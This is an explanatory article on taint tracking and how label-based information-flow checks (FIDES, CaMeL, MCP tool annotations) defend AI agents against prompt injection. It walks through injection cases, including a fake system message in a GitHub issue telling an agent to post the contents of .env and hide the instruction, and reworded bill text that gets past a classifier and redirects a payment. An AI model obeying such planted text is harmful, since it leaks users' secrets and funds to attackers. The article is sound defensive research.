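# What the accuracy record of taint tracking predicts for label-based security in AI agents

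## How taint tracking works and how its errors are counted

Taint tracking is a computer security technique that marks data by its source and follows the mark as a program copies, combines or transforms the data. When marked data is about to reach an operation where it could do harm, the tracker raises an alarm or stops the program. Programmers have used the technique since the 1980s to keep text typed by strangers out of system commands. Researchers later used it to find phone apps that send a user's location or device number to outside servers. Several defences for AI agents now work on the same principle.

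For every taint tracker, someone must specify in advance which data to mark and which operations to guard. In AI agents, this is mostly the job of the developers who build the agent's tools or connect them to it, and people in the field disagree about whether developers will get it right often enough. Older trackers needed the same kind of declarations, and researchers have spent years counting the errors that followed.

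Taint tracking is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and then allows or blocks its movement according to the label. A confidentiality label indicates who may see the data, and an integrity label indicates whether the data should be trusted. Taint tracking is usually the simplest case, with a single mark that is either present or absent.

### One program, line by line

*Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) uses a real flaw in a JavaScript package as its opening example. The program below, a simplified version, lets a website visitor look up a running process on the server by its number.

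```
1  pid = request.pid
2  cmd = "ps auxw | grep " + pid
3  exec(cmd)
```

An honest visitor sends a number such as 4312, but an attacker adds a semicolon and a second command, such as one that deletes files, and the server runs that command too.

Line 1 is a source, a place where data that must be tracked enters the program, so the tracker marks `pid`. Line 2 joins fixed text to `pid`, and the tracker applies a propagation rule, which determines what marks an output receives from its inputs. Usually, the result of joining two values is marked if either value is. In *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley write this rule as t₁ ∨ t₂, where ∨ means "or". Because `pid` is marked, `cmd` is marked too. Line 3 is a sink, an operation that marked data should not reach, because `exec` passes its text to the operating system to run. The tracker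 finds the mark on `cmd` and reports a flow from `request.pid` to `exec`.

If the developer adds a check after line 1 that rejects anything except digits, the attack no longer works, and an alarm at line 3 would be a false alarm. Such a check is called a sanitizer. It makes marked data safe, so tracking should end there. The tracker has no general way to recognise sanitizers, so somebody has to write rules for them. *Mystra* (2026), a language for describing taint rules in JavaScript, has separate constructs for introducing a mark, checking it at a sink, passing it on and clearing it. One of its clearing rules drops the mark from the result of `startsWith`, because that function returns only a yes or no for whether a text begins with certain letters.

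Most research on trackers concerns propagation, the middle step of this process, in which marks are passed on. *Practical Type-Based Taint Checking and Inference (Extended Version)* (2025) is typical in assuming that the rules about sources and sinks are supplied as input to the tool. A tracker with flawless propagation will still miss the attack above if nobody listed `request.pid` as a source.

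Tracking can also fail in the middle. Cao and colleagues had a language model rewrite line 2 to build the same command text from a list of pieces, using JavaScript's `join` function with a vertical bar as the separator. They tested CodeQL, the analyser behind GitHub's code scanning. Its rules for this kind of attack cover `join` only when the separator is a single space, so CodeQL lost the mark at that call and no longer raised an alert, although the flaw was still there.

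### From Denning's lattice to present-day trackers

The theory dates from 1976, when Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* assigned every file, variable or user to a security class and defined which classes information may flow into. Its important rule is that a value derived from inputs in classes A and B belongs to the lowest class that lies above both, written A ⊕ B. The classes form a lattice if every pair has a unique lowest class above it and a unique highest class below it. In Denning's example of a system holding medical, financial and criminal records, a document that draws on medical and financial records may go only to a place cleared for at least those two categories.

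The same rule for combining labels works for integrity if "trusted" is the low class and "untrusted" the high one, so a value computed from any untrusted input is itself untrusted. The tracker applied this rule at line 2. Denning also showed that when flow permissions are transitive (if A may flow to B and B to C, then A may flow to C), a sequence of individually secure operations is itself secure. This is why a tracker can check a program one step at a time.

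The label that ⊕ gives to combined data is never lower than the label of any input. Lowering a label requires a deliberate exception. Declassification lifts a secrecy restriction, as when a hospital publishes an average computed from private records. Endorsement, such as the digits-only check, treats untrusted data as trusted. If a system has too few of these exceptions, restrictive labels build up over a run until they block useful actions, a problem called label creep.

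Perl, a scripting language popular for early websites, brought a version of the idea with a single mark to working programmers, and had it in some form by 1989. In taint mode, Perl marks command-line arguments, environment variables and everything the program reads from files. The program stops with an error if marked data would reach a system command or an operation that changes files, unless the programmer has cleared the mark. Perl's security manual describes the mechanism as "intended to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought". According to the manual, the checks suit programmers who trust their own code but not the people who will use it, and offer little protection against a program whose author means harm.

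Perl's tracker is dynamic. It keeps a mark beside each value while the program runs. A static tracker reads the code without running it. Static tracking also dates from the 1970s, when *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) described a compiler that certifies a program before it runs. A dynamic tracker observes real values, but only along the path that a particular run takes. A static tracker covers all the paths, including some that no run could follow, but it usually cannot read the code of every library the program calls. For the libraries it cannot read, it relies on summaries, which are short handwritten descriptions of how marks pass through them.

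Taint trackers differ in how they handle a call to a function that has no summary. CodeQL passes no mark through the call, so it misses some real flows. Some trackers for Android phones instead assume that a system function returns marked data whenever any of its inputs is marked, according to *Analyzing Android Taint Analysis Tools* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues. This catches more of the real flows but also reports some flows that don't exist.

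### Explicit and implicit flows

In the three-line program the attacker's text physically travels from request to command. Denning called this an explicit flow. Information can also move without anything being copied, and Denning and Denning give a compact example:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Suppose x is a secret that is either 0 or 1, and a program sets y to 1, then changes it to 0 only if x is 0. No statement copies x into y, but y ends up equal to x, so anyone who can read y knows x. This is an implicit flow, in which the secret affects y by determining which branch runs. When x is 1, the assignment inside the branch never runs, so a dynamic tracker has no operation at which to mark y as tainted. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that purely dynamic tracking cannot handle such flows accurately, because that requires comparing several possible paths and a run follows only one.

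One way to track implicit flows is to mark everything written inside a branch whose condition depends on marked data. Denning describes an early design of this kind, Fenton's Data Mark Machine, which attached a security class to the program's current position as well as to its data. This method marks a lot of data, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it can produce many false alarms. Most practical tools don't track implicit flows. Of the three Android trackers Zhang and colleagues compared, two had the feature switched off by default and the third lacked it. Perl likewise leaves the result unmarked when a marked value only selects between two fixed strings.

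Zhang and colleagues turned off implicit-flow tracking in every tool they compared and adjusted the expected leak counts to match. For example, they set the expected count to zero for a test app whose designers had documented two leaks. This is fair to the tools, but it means the reported recall covers only explicit flows.

Some error is unavoidable. Denning and Denning proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether a forbidden flow will occur in some execution. Their argument puts an undecidable question, whether a computation ever halts, in the condition of an `if` statement. They instead used a stricter test that rejects any program whose text specifies a forbidden flow, even if the flow could never happen. The test therefore rejects some harmless programs, such as one that copies a secret only when x is both zero and nonzero.

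### Counting the errors

Schwartz and colleagues distinguish over-tainting, which marks data that should not be marked, from under-tainting, which loses a mark that should have stayed. A single design decision often reduces one error and increases the other. Their example is tcpdump, a program that prints network traffic. It uses the first byte of each incoming packet to pick a printing function from its own table. If the tracker passes the mark from the byte to the function it selects, every non-trivial run of tcpdump sets off an alarm. If it doesn't, an attacker could use the same kind of lookup in a less careful program to redirect execution to any address in memory without being detected.

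Researchers mostly score trackers by the flows they report, because reports are easier to check than marks on individual values. (An over-tainted value that never reaches a sink triggers no report.) Each flow falls into one of these groups:

- a true positive (TP) is a real flow that the tracker reports
- a false positive (FP) is a reported flow that is not real, or not dangerous
- a false negative (FN) is a real flow that the tracker misses.

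Zhang and colleagues compute the standard measures from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F-measure = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program contains 40 real flows and a tracker reports 50 flows, 30 of them real. Its precision is 30/50, or 60%, and its recall is 30/40, or 75%. Its F-measure, which combines the two, is about 67%. When precision and recall differ widely, the F-measure is closer to the lower score than a simple average would be, so a tool can't score well by reporting everything. A tracker with 100% recall and 1% precision gets an F-measure of about 2%.

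Studies differ on whether a false alarm is only a reported flow that doesn't exist, or also a real flow that is harmless. If marked data reaches a sink and the user wanted it to, one researcher will count a true positive and another a false alarm. Precision figures are comparable only between studies that use the same definition.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, since someone can go through the tracker's reports and judge each one. Measuring recall requires knowing how many real flows the program has, including those the tracker never reported, and programs don't come with a list of them. Cao and colleagues write that a taint analyser has "no complete oracle", meaning no reference that gives the right set of alerts for an arbitrary program. Pooling the findings of several tools does not solve this, because a flow that all of them miss is left out of the count, which inflates every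 tool's measured recall.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the expected flows by hand for 25 apps from the Google Play store and found 82. To keep the search manageable, they chose apps in which they already knew a flow had to exist, such as apps with a login screen, which must send the password somewhere, and spyware, for which security companies had published descriptions of what was stolen. Their list is therefore reliable for those kinds of flow but a weak guide to others. Even for small programs written specially as tests, the researchers' expected flows differed from the designers' own documentation in 33 of 182 cases, often because a different list of sources and sinks changes which flows count. Two of the researchers, working separately, disagreed with each other on seven.

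Cao and colleagues started from confirmed flaws that CodeQL already detected, changed the code while keeping each flaw, and checked whether CodeQL still flagged it. This method finds misses without needing a full list of flows, but it excludes flaws that CodeQL missed from the outset, so it measures robustness rather than recall.

### Two calculations with invented numbers

A taint tracker catches a harmful flow only if the source is labelled correctly, the mark survives propagation, and the sink is labelled correctly. If each of these steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the tracker catches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73% of harmful flows. Perfecting one step, for instance with a propagation engine that never drops a mark, raises the figure only to 81%. To catch 95% of harmful flows, each step would need to succeed about 98.3% of the time.

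Independence is a strong assumption. A hurried developer may get both the source and the sink wrong, so that failures fall on the same flows and fewer flows are affected in total. The tracker catches 90% of flows if the failures coincide completely and 70% if no two fall on the same flow. The chain is also rarely a single step. With ten operations between source and sink, each keeping the mark 98% of the time, the mark survives the chain in about 82% of cases, before counting errors at the source or sink.

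The other calculation concerns false alarms when attacks are rare. It uses the false positive rate, the share of harmless flows that the tracker flags. Suppose 10 of 10,000 flows into sinks are attacks. The tracker catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless flows.

| | Attacks | Harmless flows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
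| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 8% of the alarms are real. Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

On a test set in which half of the 10,000 flows are attacks, the same tracker flags 4,500 of the attacks and 50 harmless flows, for a precision of 99%. A precision score from a test set with many attacks is therefore of little use for predicting what users will see in ordinary work, unless the false positive rate is reported with it.

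### AI agents, their tools and MCP

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, functions that it can call to read a mailbox, edit a file or send a message. Tools also bring in text written by strangers, which makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. Someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the problem to the lack of a security boundary in current language models between an application's own instructions and untrusted content in the same prompt. Taint tracking is meant to put a boundary outside the model. The tool that fetches a web page becomes a source, the tool that sends a message becomes a sink, and software around the model tracks marked data from one to the other.

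Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) dates its latest version to 28 July 2026. Programs that offer tools over MCP, called servers, can describe how a tool behaves in an optional field called the tool annotation. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Model Context Protocol) lists properties that include whether the tool only reads data and whether it can destroy data. An annotation is a developer-supplied label, written by whoever built the tool or connected it to the agent, with no independent check. Perl's designers could assume that a program's author was honest and only its users were suspect, but the author of an MCP server may be a stranger to the person whose agent calls it.

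## How AI agents use labels, and the case for relying on them

People who build label checks into agents assume that the model will sometimes be fooled. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's hidden instruction. On this view, ordinary code should stop an attack just before the agent acts, by comparing labels and ignoring the wording of the text.

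### The case for checking labels

Many other defences depend on recognising an attack. PIGuard, for example, is a classifier that removes sentences resembling injected instructions before the agent reads them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data. PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks. The researchers then had a second language model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, knowing only how often each version had worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

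One attack targeted a user who asked the agent to pay a December bill. The standard version put a message to the "AI assistant" in the bill, and PIGuard deleted most of it. The rewritten version was a notice that the payee's account had changed, written in the same style as the rest of the bill. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker.

A label check treats both versions alike. Outsiders can influence the bill, so any account number taken from it is untrusted. A rule that allows payments only to trusted account numbers therefore blocks the transfer. It would also block payment of a genuine bill whose account number appears nowhere else.

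Microsoft argues that people can audit the guarantees such checks give, because an attacker cannot change the labels and the check does not depend on the model's judgement. The attacker chooses the words in an email, but the tool's code attaches the label before the model sees any of them. Developers can also finish the labeling, because an agent has a limited set of tools to go through, whereas nobody can list every way to phrase an attack. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), a guide for developers, says that "you just label your data sources once" and the software does the rest.

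### FIDES, step by step

Microsoft's researchers built these ideas into FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. An agent works in a loop in which the model reads the conversation so far and either answers the user or requests a tool call. The software around the model makes the call and adds the result to the conversation. Because the model can only request calls, this software can refuse them.

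FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data in this loop. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public or secret in the simplest version, while a more detailed version lists the people who may read the data. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start out as trusted and public. Other data gets its labels from the tool that fetches it. The tool can label fields separately, so an email's timestamp can be trusted while its body is untrusted.

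Labels combine by Denning's rule, so one untrusted input makes the output untrusted. For reader lists, the combined label is the intersection. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see them yet, has written to ask about them. A reply that draws on both emails has the reader list

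{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

and the agent may not send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the list would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out. There is no attacker in this example, so the check also catches ordinary mistakes.

The language model is the hardest part of the loop to track because it is difficult to tell which parts of its input influenced its output. FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model has read, much as some Android trackers give the output of a system function they cannot analyze the combined label of its inputs.

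Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- a call with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted
- a call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is on the data's reader list, or R ⊆ S for recipients R and permitted readers S.

The reader rule alone limits the damage from an injection but does not stop it, since an attacker can still trigger calls that leak nothing. Under the integrity rule alone, secret data can still go to outsiders, but only when no untrusted text has influenced the decision. The researchers assume that the user intended such a disclosure. Policies can also treat a tool call's arguments differently. For a tool that sends messages, a developer might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message.

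### Hidden variables and the model without tools

With these steps alone, an agent soon gets stuck. After it reads one outside email, everything the model produces is untrusted, and the integrity rule blocks every consequential action for the rest of the run. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email out of the model's sight. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the user asks the agent to send the top three emails to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service, the model can request:

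```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to=colleague, message=#read_emails_0)
```

Here `#read_emails_0` stands for text that the model has not seen. FIDES fills in the text when it makes the call. The message body is untrusted, but the decision to send it and the choice of recipient are still trusted.

If the user wants a summary instead, some model has to read the emails. FIDES passes them to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. The developer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. Instructions hidden in an email can still spoil the summary, for example by telling the model to return an empty one (Costa and colleagues give this example). But they cannot make the quarantined model call a tool, and FIDES stores its answer in another untrusted variable.

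Some tasks require the main model to learn something from untrusted text. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry only if one of the emails asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and record that restriction in the answer's label. In a form of endorsement, a policy may then let the main model act on the answer, because a yes or no can't contain instructions, while still refusing free text from the same emails. An attacker can still turn a no into a yes, so the developer has to decide which actions to allow despite that risk.

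### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, pairing each task with every attack goal in the same setting. They used GPT-4o as both the main and the quarantined model, and assumed the attacker knew the names of the agent's tools.

AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers added them. To assign integrity labels, they looked up where the benchmark places its attacks and marked a field as untrusted if any attack used it. For example, if an attack appeared in the body of any email, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. This tests the checking machinery separately from the labeling, since no attack can arrive through a field with the wrong label, but the developer of a real agent has no such list of attacks.

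Against an agent with no defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With hidden variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, about the same as the 20 that got past a defence in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start. With policy checks on, the researchers counted no successes. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspection. Across the systems they tested, the successes they discounted included actions that the policies allowed, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and leaked nothing. The zero therefore means that no attack got past the policies as the researchers had written them.

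The table shows the share of user tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | No defence | Policy checks only | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES is 8 points ahead in the paper's main comparison, which is between the last two columns, but its completion rate is 34 points lower than an undefended agent's.

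Part of this loss comes from the model's trouble with variables. GPT-4o sometimes confused their names or made unnecessary calls that brought in untrusted data. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over policy checks alone grew to 16 points. The rest of the loss comes from the policies. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the main model to choose its next step based on what it has read, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is designed to prevent. The tested version left out the yes-or-no mechanism because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it.

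One banking task shows how much depends on the choice of labels. The user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent could see amounts and dates, which the researchers had labelled as trusted, but not descriptions. It decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password, which the policies allowed. The researchers trusted amounts because no attack in the benchmark uses them, but at a real bank, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount.

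### A malicious GitHub issue

In May 2026 Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft illustrates FIDES with an agent that sorts issues (bug reports and requests) in a GitHub repository. The agent has tools to read issues, post comments, and read and write files.

An attacker opens a public issue about a failed build on macOS. Below the error message, the attacker adds a paragraph disguised as a system message. In it, the attacker claims that the user has already approved access to the repository's secrets, and tells the agent to read `.env`, a file that often holds passwords and keys, post the contents as a comment, and not mention the instruction. To stop the attack, the agent's developer has to declare the following.

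| Tool | What the developer declares | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | The result is untrusted, and is public or private depending on the repository | Makes the run untrusted |
| `read_file` | The result is private | Makes the run private |
| `post_comment` | Accepts public data at most | Blocks comments once the run is private |
| `write_file` | Refuses untrusted content | Blocks file changes once the run is untrusted |

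The agent calls `read_issue`, and the run becomes untrusted. In the configuration Microsoft describes, the main model receives the raw text. Suppose the model follows the attacker's instructions and calls `read_file(".env")`. The framework allows this call, but the contents arrive with a private label, so the run is now both untrusted and private. When the model calls `post_comment` with the secrets in the text, the framework blocks the call because the tool accepts only public data. If the attacker had asked the agent to overwrite a configuration file instead, the framework would have blocked `write_file` because the run was untrusted. By default, the framework also hides the issue text in a variable, and it applies the same checks.

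Each of these blocks depends on declarations for two tools. The limit on `post_comment` works only if the developer has marked the output of `read_file` as private, and the refusal on `write_file` works only if the output of `read_issue` is marked untrusted. If the developer forgets to label `read_file`, the framework treats the contents of `.env` as trusted and public, and lets the agent post the secrets in a comment.

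One policy in Microsoft's guide also doesn't match its description. According to the introduction, FIDES refuses to call `post_comment` while any untrusted content is in scope. But the code sets only a confidentiality limit on that tool, and in the walkthrough the comment fails only because the agent has read private data. If the agent had read no private data, the policy would let it follow an instruction in an issue to post a link to a malicious download. A developer who relied on the introduction would expect that comment to be blocked.

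For tools that an agent reaches over MCP, the server can supply the labels. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add them to GitHub's own MCP server, which now marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. For servers without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway that sits between the agent and the server. Someone still has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels from its arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. Microsoft suggests tool annotations as a shortcut. For example, the agent could call a tool without further checks if its annotation describes it as read-only and closed to the outside world. This protection depends on the annotation being accurate.

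### CaMeL: planning before reading

FIDES lets the main model choose each step as it goes. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), sets the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls a quarantined model that has no tools. The plan below simplifies an example from that paper.

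```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: " + messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The program is complete before the agent reads the first message, so an instruction hidden in the channel cannot add a fourth line, but it can still corrupt a value. If an attacker posts their own address as Bob's, the program runs as written and sends the message to the attacker.

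CaMeL uses labels to deal with this second problem. The interpreter labels each value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). `email` inherits the channel's messages as a source, so it is untrusted. Before each call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or refuses the call based on the tool, the arguments and their labels. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the policy for changing a bank password allows the call if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise, it refuses the call and gives the reason.

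A similar policy on `send_direct_message` would stop the message to the false Bob. It would also stop a message to the real Bob if his address appeared only in the channel.

All this takes a lot of writing. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL's set-up for AgentDojo has policies for 28 tools that change something and rules for labelling the output of 46 that don't. The total, 74, is the number of tools in the whole benchmark according to *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), so CaMeL's developers apparently went through every tool by hand.

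CaMeL also needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) points out. An ordinary agent can call a tool, look at the result and work out its structure, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code that takes the result apart without ever seeing it. AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not include return formats, so the researchers had to add them for every tool to get reasonable performance, as the original CaMeL evaluation had also done. They regard this as a modest, one-time job. A mistake in a return format is less dangerous than a mistake in a label, because it is more likely to make the program fail than to let an attack through.

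### How CaMeL performed in later tests

According to Peters-Gill and colleagues' summary of the original evaluation on AgentDojo, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that filter tools, mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after that text, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Tests by other researchers in 2026 confirmed the security but often found a much larger drop in completed tasks.

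Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with its original code and policies on the banking, Slack and travel parts of AgentDojo, which together have 57 user tasks and 389 combinations of task and attack. The attack figures below are for the rewritten attacks that defeated PIGuard.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
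| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

Rewriting the attacks made almost no difference to CaMeL, as its designers would predict. All the attacks that succeeded were in the travel part. Xu and colleagues note that one of the travel attacks only requires the agent to include a particular sentence in its final answer. That gives a check on tool calls nothing to block, which may explain these successes. With CaMeL, the task completion rate fell by between 25 and 51 percentage points, and on four of the five models this was the largest drop of any defence in the study.

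Xu and colleagues left out that travel attack and tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small (at most 12 billion parameters). Against CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on a single model, while 2,322 succeeded against undefended agents. CaMeL completed 24.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and used more than three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for).

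Much of the loss came from programs that failed to run. This happened in more than 15% of cases on eight of the 15 models, and in 68% on Granite-4.2-8B, because the model returned no code. Attacks also fail when an agent does nothing, so inactivity partly explains the low attack rate on the weakest models.

Stronger models write better plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered scores by 21.6 points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning ahead. Policies would block further tasks. In a test on AgentDojo with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, Nikolaou and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks, and that at least 17 of the others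 failed because a policy blocked them.

Labels also have less measurable benefit for strong models. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-5.5. In Ma and colleagues' test of Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate by 1.3 percentage points and the task completion rate by 30 points. Someone who trusts these attack rates could reasonably decide that labels aren't worth the lost tasks. The argument for labels is that the rates cover only the attacks in the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the GPT-5.5 result as general immunity and cite a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model they tried.

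### What the guarantee assumes

Both systems' developers say their guarantees do not depend on probability. Given the same labels and policy, the check always makes the same decision to allow or block. The guarantee holds only if the data has correct labels, the tools have correct policies and the software passes the labels on correctly. Under those conditions, no wording of an attack can cause a tool call that the policies forbid. Ma and colleagues state the policy condition when they describe CaMeL as immune to reworded attacks "whenever their policies are correctly specified".

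Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that software can infer them. For example, they infer an email's readers from its sender and recipients, although someone may have shared it more widely. Missing those extra readers is a safe error, because it blocks messages that would have been harmless. The opposite error, such as putting a trusted label on a field that outsiders can fill in, gives attackers a way in. The researchers also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, which is not always true of an MCP server written by a stranger.

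Policies have to fit the set of tools. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, coding and everyday tasks, because it would have needed extensive new policies. They note that in an earlier evaluation on AgentDyn, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model, and no attacks succeeded.

Even with perfect labels and policies, FIDES covers only explicit flows. Someone who can watch the order of an agent's tool calls may still learn something about the secret data that influenced it. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this would in effect mean forbidding any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. Peters-Gill and colleagues, citing work by Garby and colleagues, report a related gap in CaMeL's interpreter. A variable can keep its trusted label even though its value depends on an untrusted condition, particularly when the program skips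 the branch that would have changed the variable. Denning and Denning's two-line program, in which y reveals x without any copying, has the same structure.

Labels can also get lost between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without security policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary, which still contained the instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted because it came in as a user request, and it sent the email. The researchers fixed this by passing untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that keeps their labels.

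A wrong label causes no error message, and the check allows the call as if the label were correct. An attack on a model that relies on its own judgement may succeed once and fail the next time, but a check with a wrong label will keep allowing the same attack until someone corrects the label.

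## Doubts about labels that developers write, and a middle view

Because nothing signals that a label is wrong, sceptics ask why anyone should trust the labels. MCP's designers argued about this before adding tool annotations, and their compromise still shapes the standard.

### The four hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had tool annotations since March 2025. An annotation can contain a display name and four yes-or-no fields. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post on the MCP blog, gives examples of how a client (the application that connects an agent to MCP servers) might use them.

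| Field | What "true" means | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something and not just add to it | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Check the output for untrusted content |

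The last field is the closest to a source label in taint tracking. Two honest developers could fill it in differently for the same tool, because "outside" may mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's own computer, depending on where the server runs.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote while reviewing the original proposal that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it. He wondered how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display name, and especially those that describe what a tool does.

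Suppose a stranger's server offers a tool that deletes files and declares it read-only. A client that relies on the declaration skips the confirmation dialog, so the user gets no chance to refuse. An honest warning from the same server would add little, because clients should already treat a tool with no annotations as dangerous. Only a hint that the tool is safe would change how such a client behaves, and a malicious developer would forge that kind of hint.

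MCP's designers decided to call every field a hint. Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them. This leaves open how a client should decide which servers to trust. According to the blog post, most clients trust every server the user installs. A user who installs a server for one tool therefore also accepts its developer's description of all its other tools.

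### A hint or a contract

By March 2026, MCP contributors were discussing five proposals for new annotations, and the post suggested questions for judging them. One is whether the annotation would change a client's behavior. Another is whether it is "a hint or a contract". A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. The display name counts as a hint, since the worst outcome is a bad name on the screen. The post treats an annotation that is valuable only when true as a contract, which belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the permission system or the software that runs the tools.

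By this test, the labels in FIDES and CaMeL are contracts, because the guarantees hold only if the labels are right. Microsoft's shortcut allows any tool annotated as read-only and closed to the outside world, so it also uses two hints as a contract.

The post advises client developers to use annotations for convenience and to rely on firmer controls for safety guarantees, such as a sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses. A sandbox that blocks all outgoing connections works regardless of what a tool's developer has declared. But if the agent needs to send email, the sandbox has to allow connections to the mail server, and it can't then distinguish a harmless email from one that leaks a salary list. Label checks are meant for this case, so a sandbox can replace them only for agents that can work without sending anything out.

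According to the post, a tool's annotation also cannot show how risky the tool is in a particular session. A tool that searches emails becomes dangerous when the agent can also read a stranger's text and send data out. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Researchers demonstrated it with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. Taint tracking handles combinations better than fixed hints because it follows what the agent has already read, but it still depends on what developers declare about each tool.

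### When correct labels stop helping

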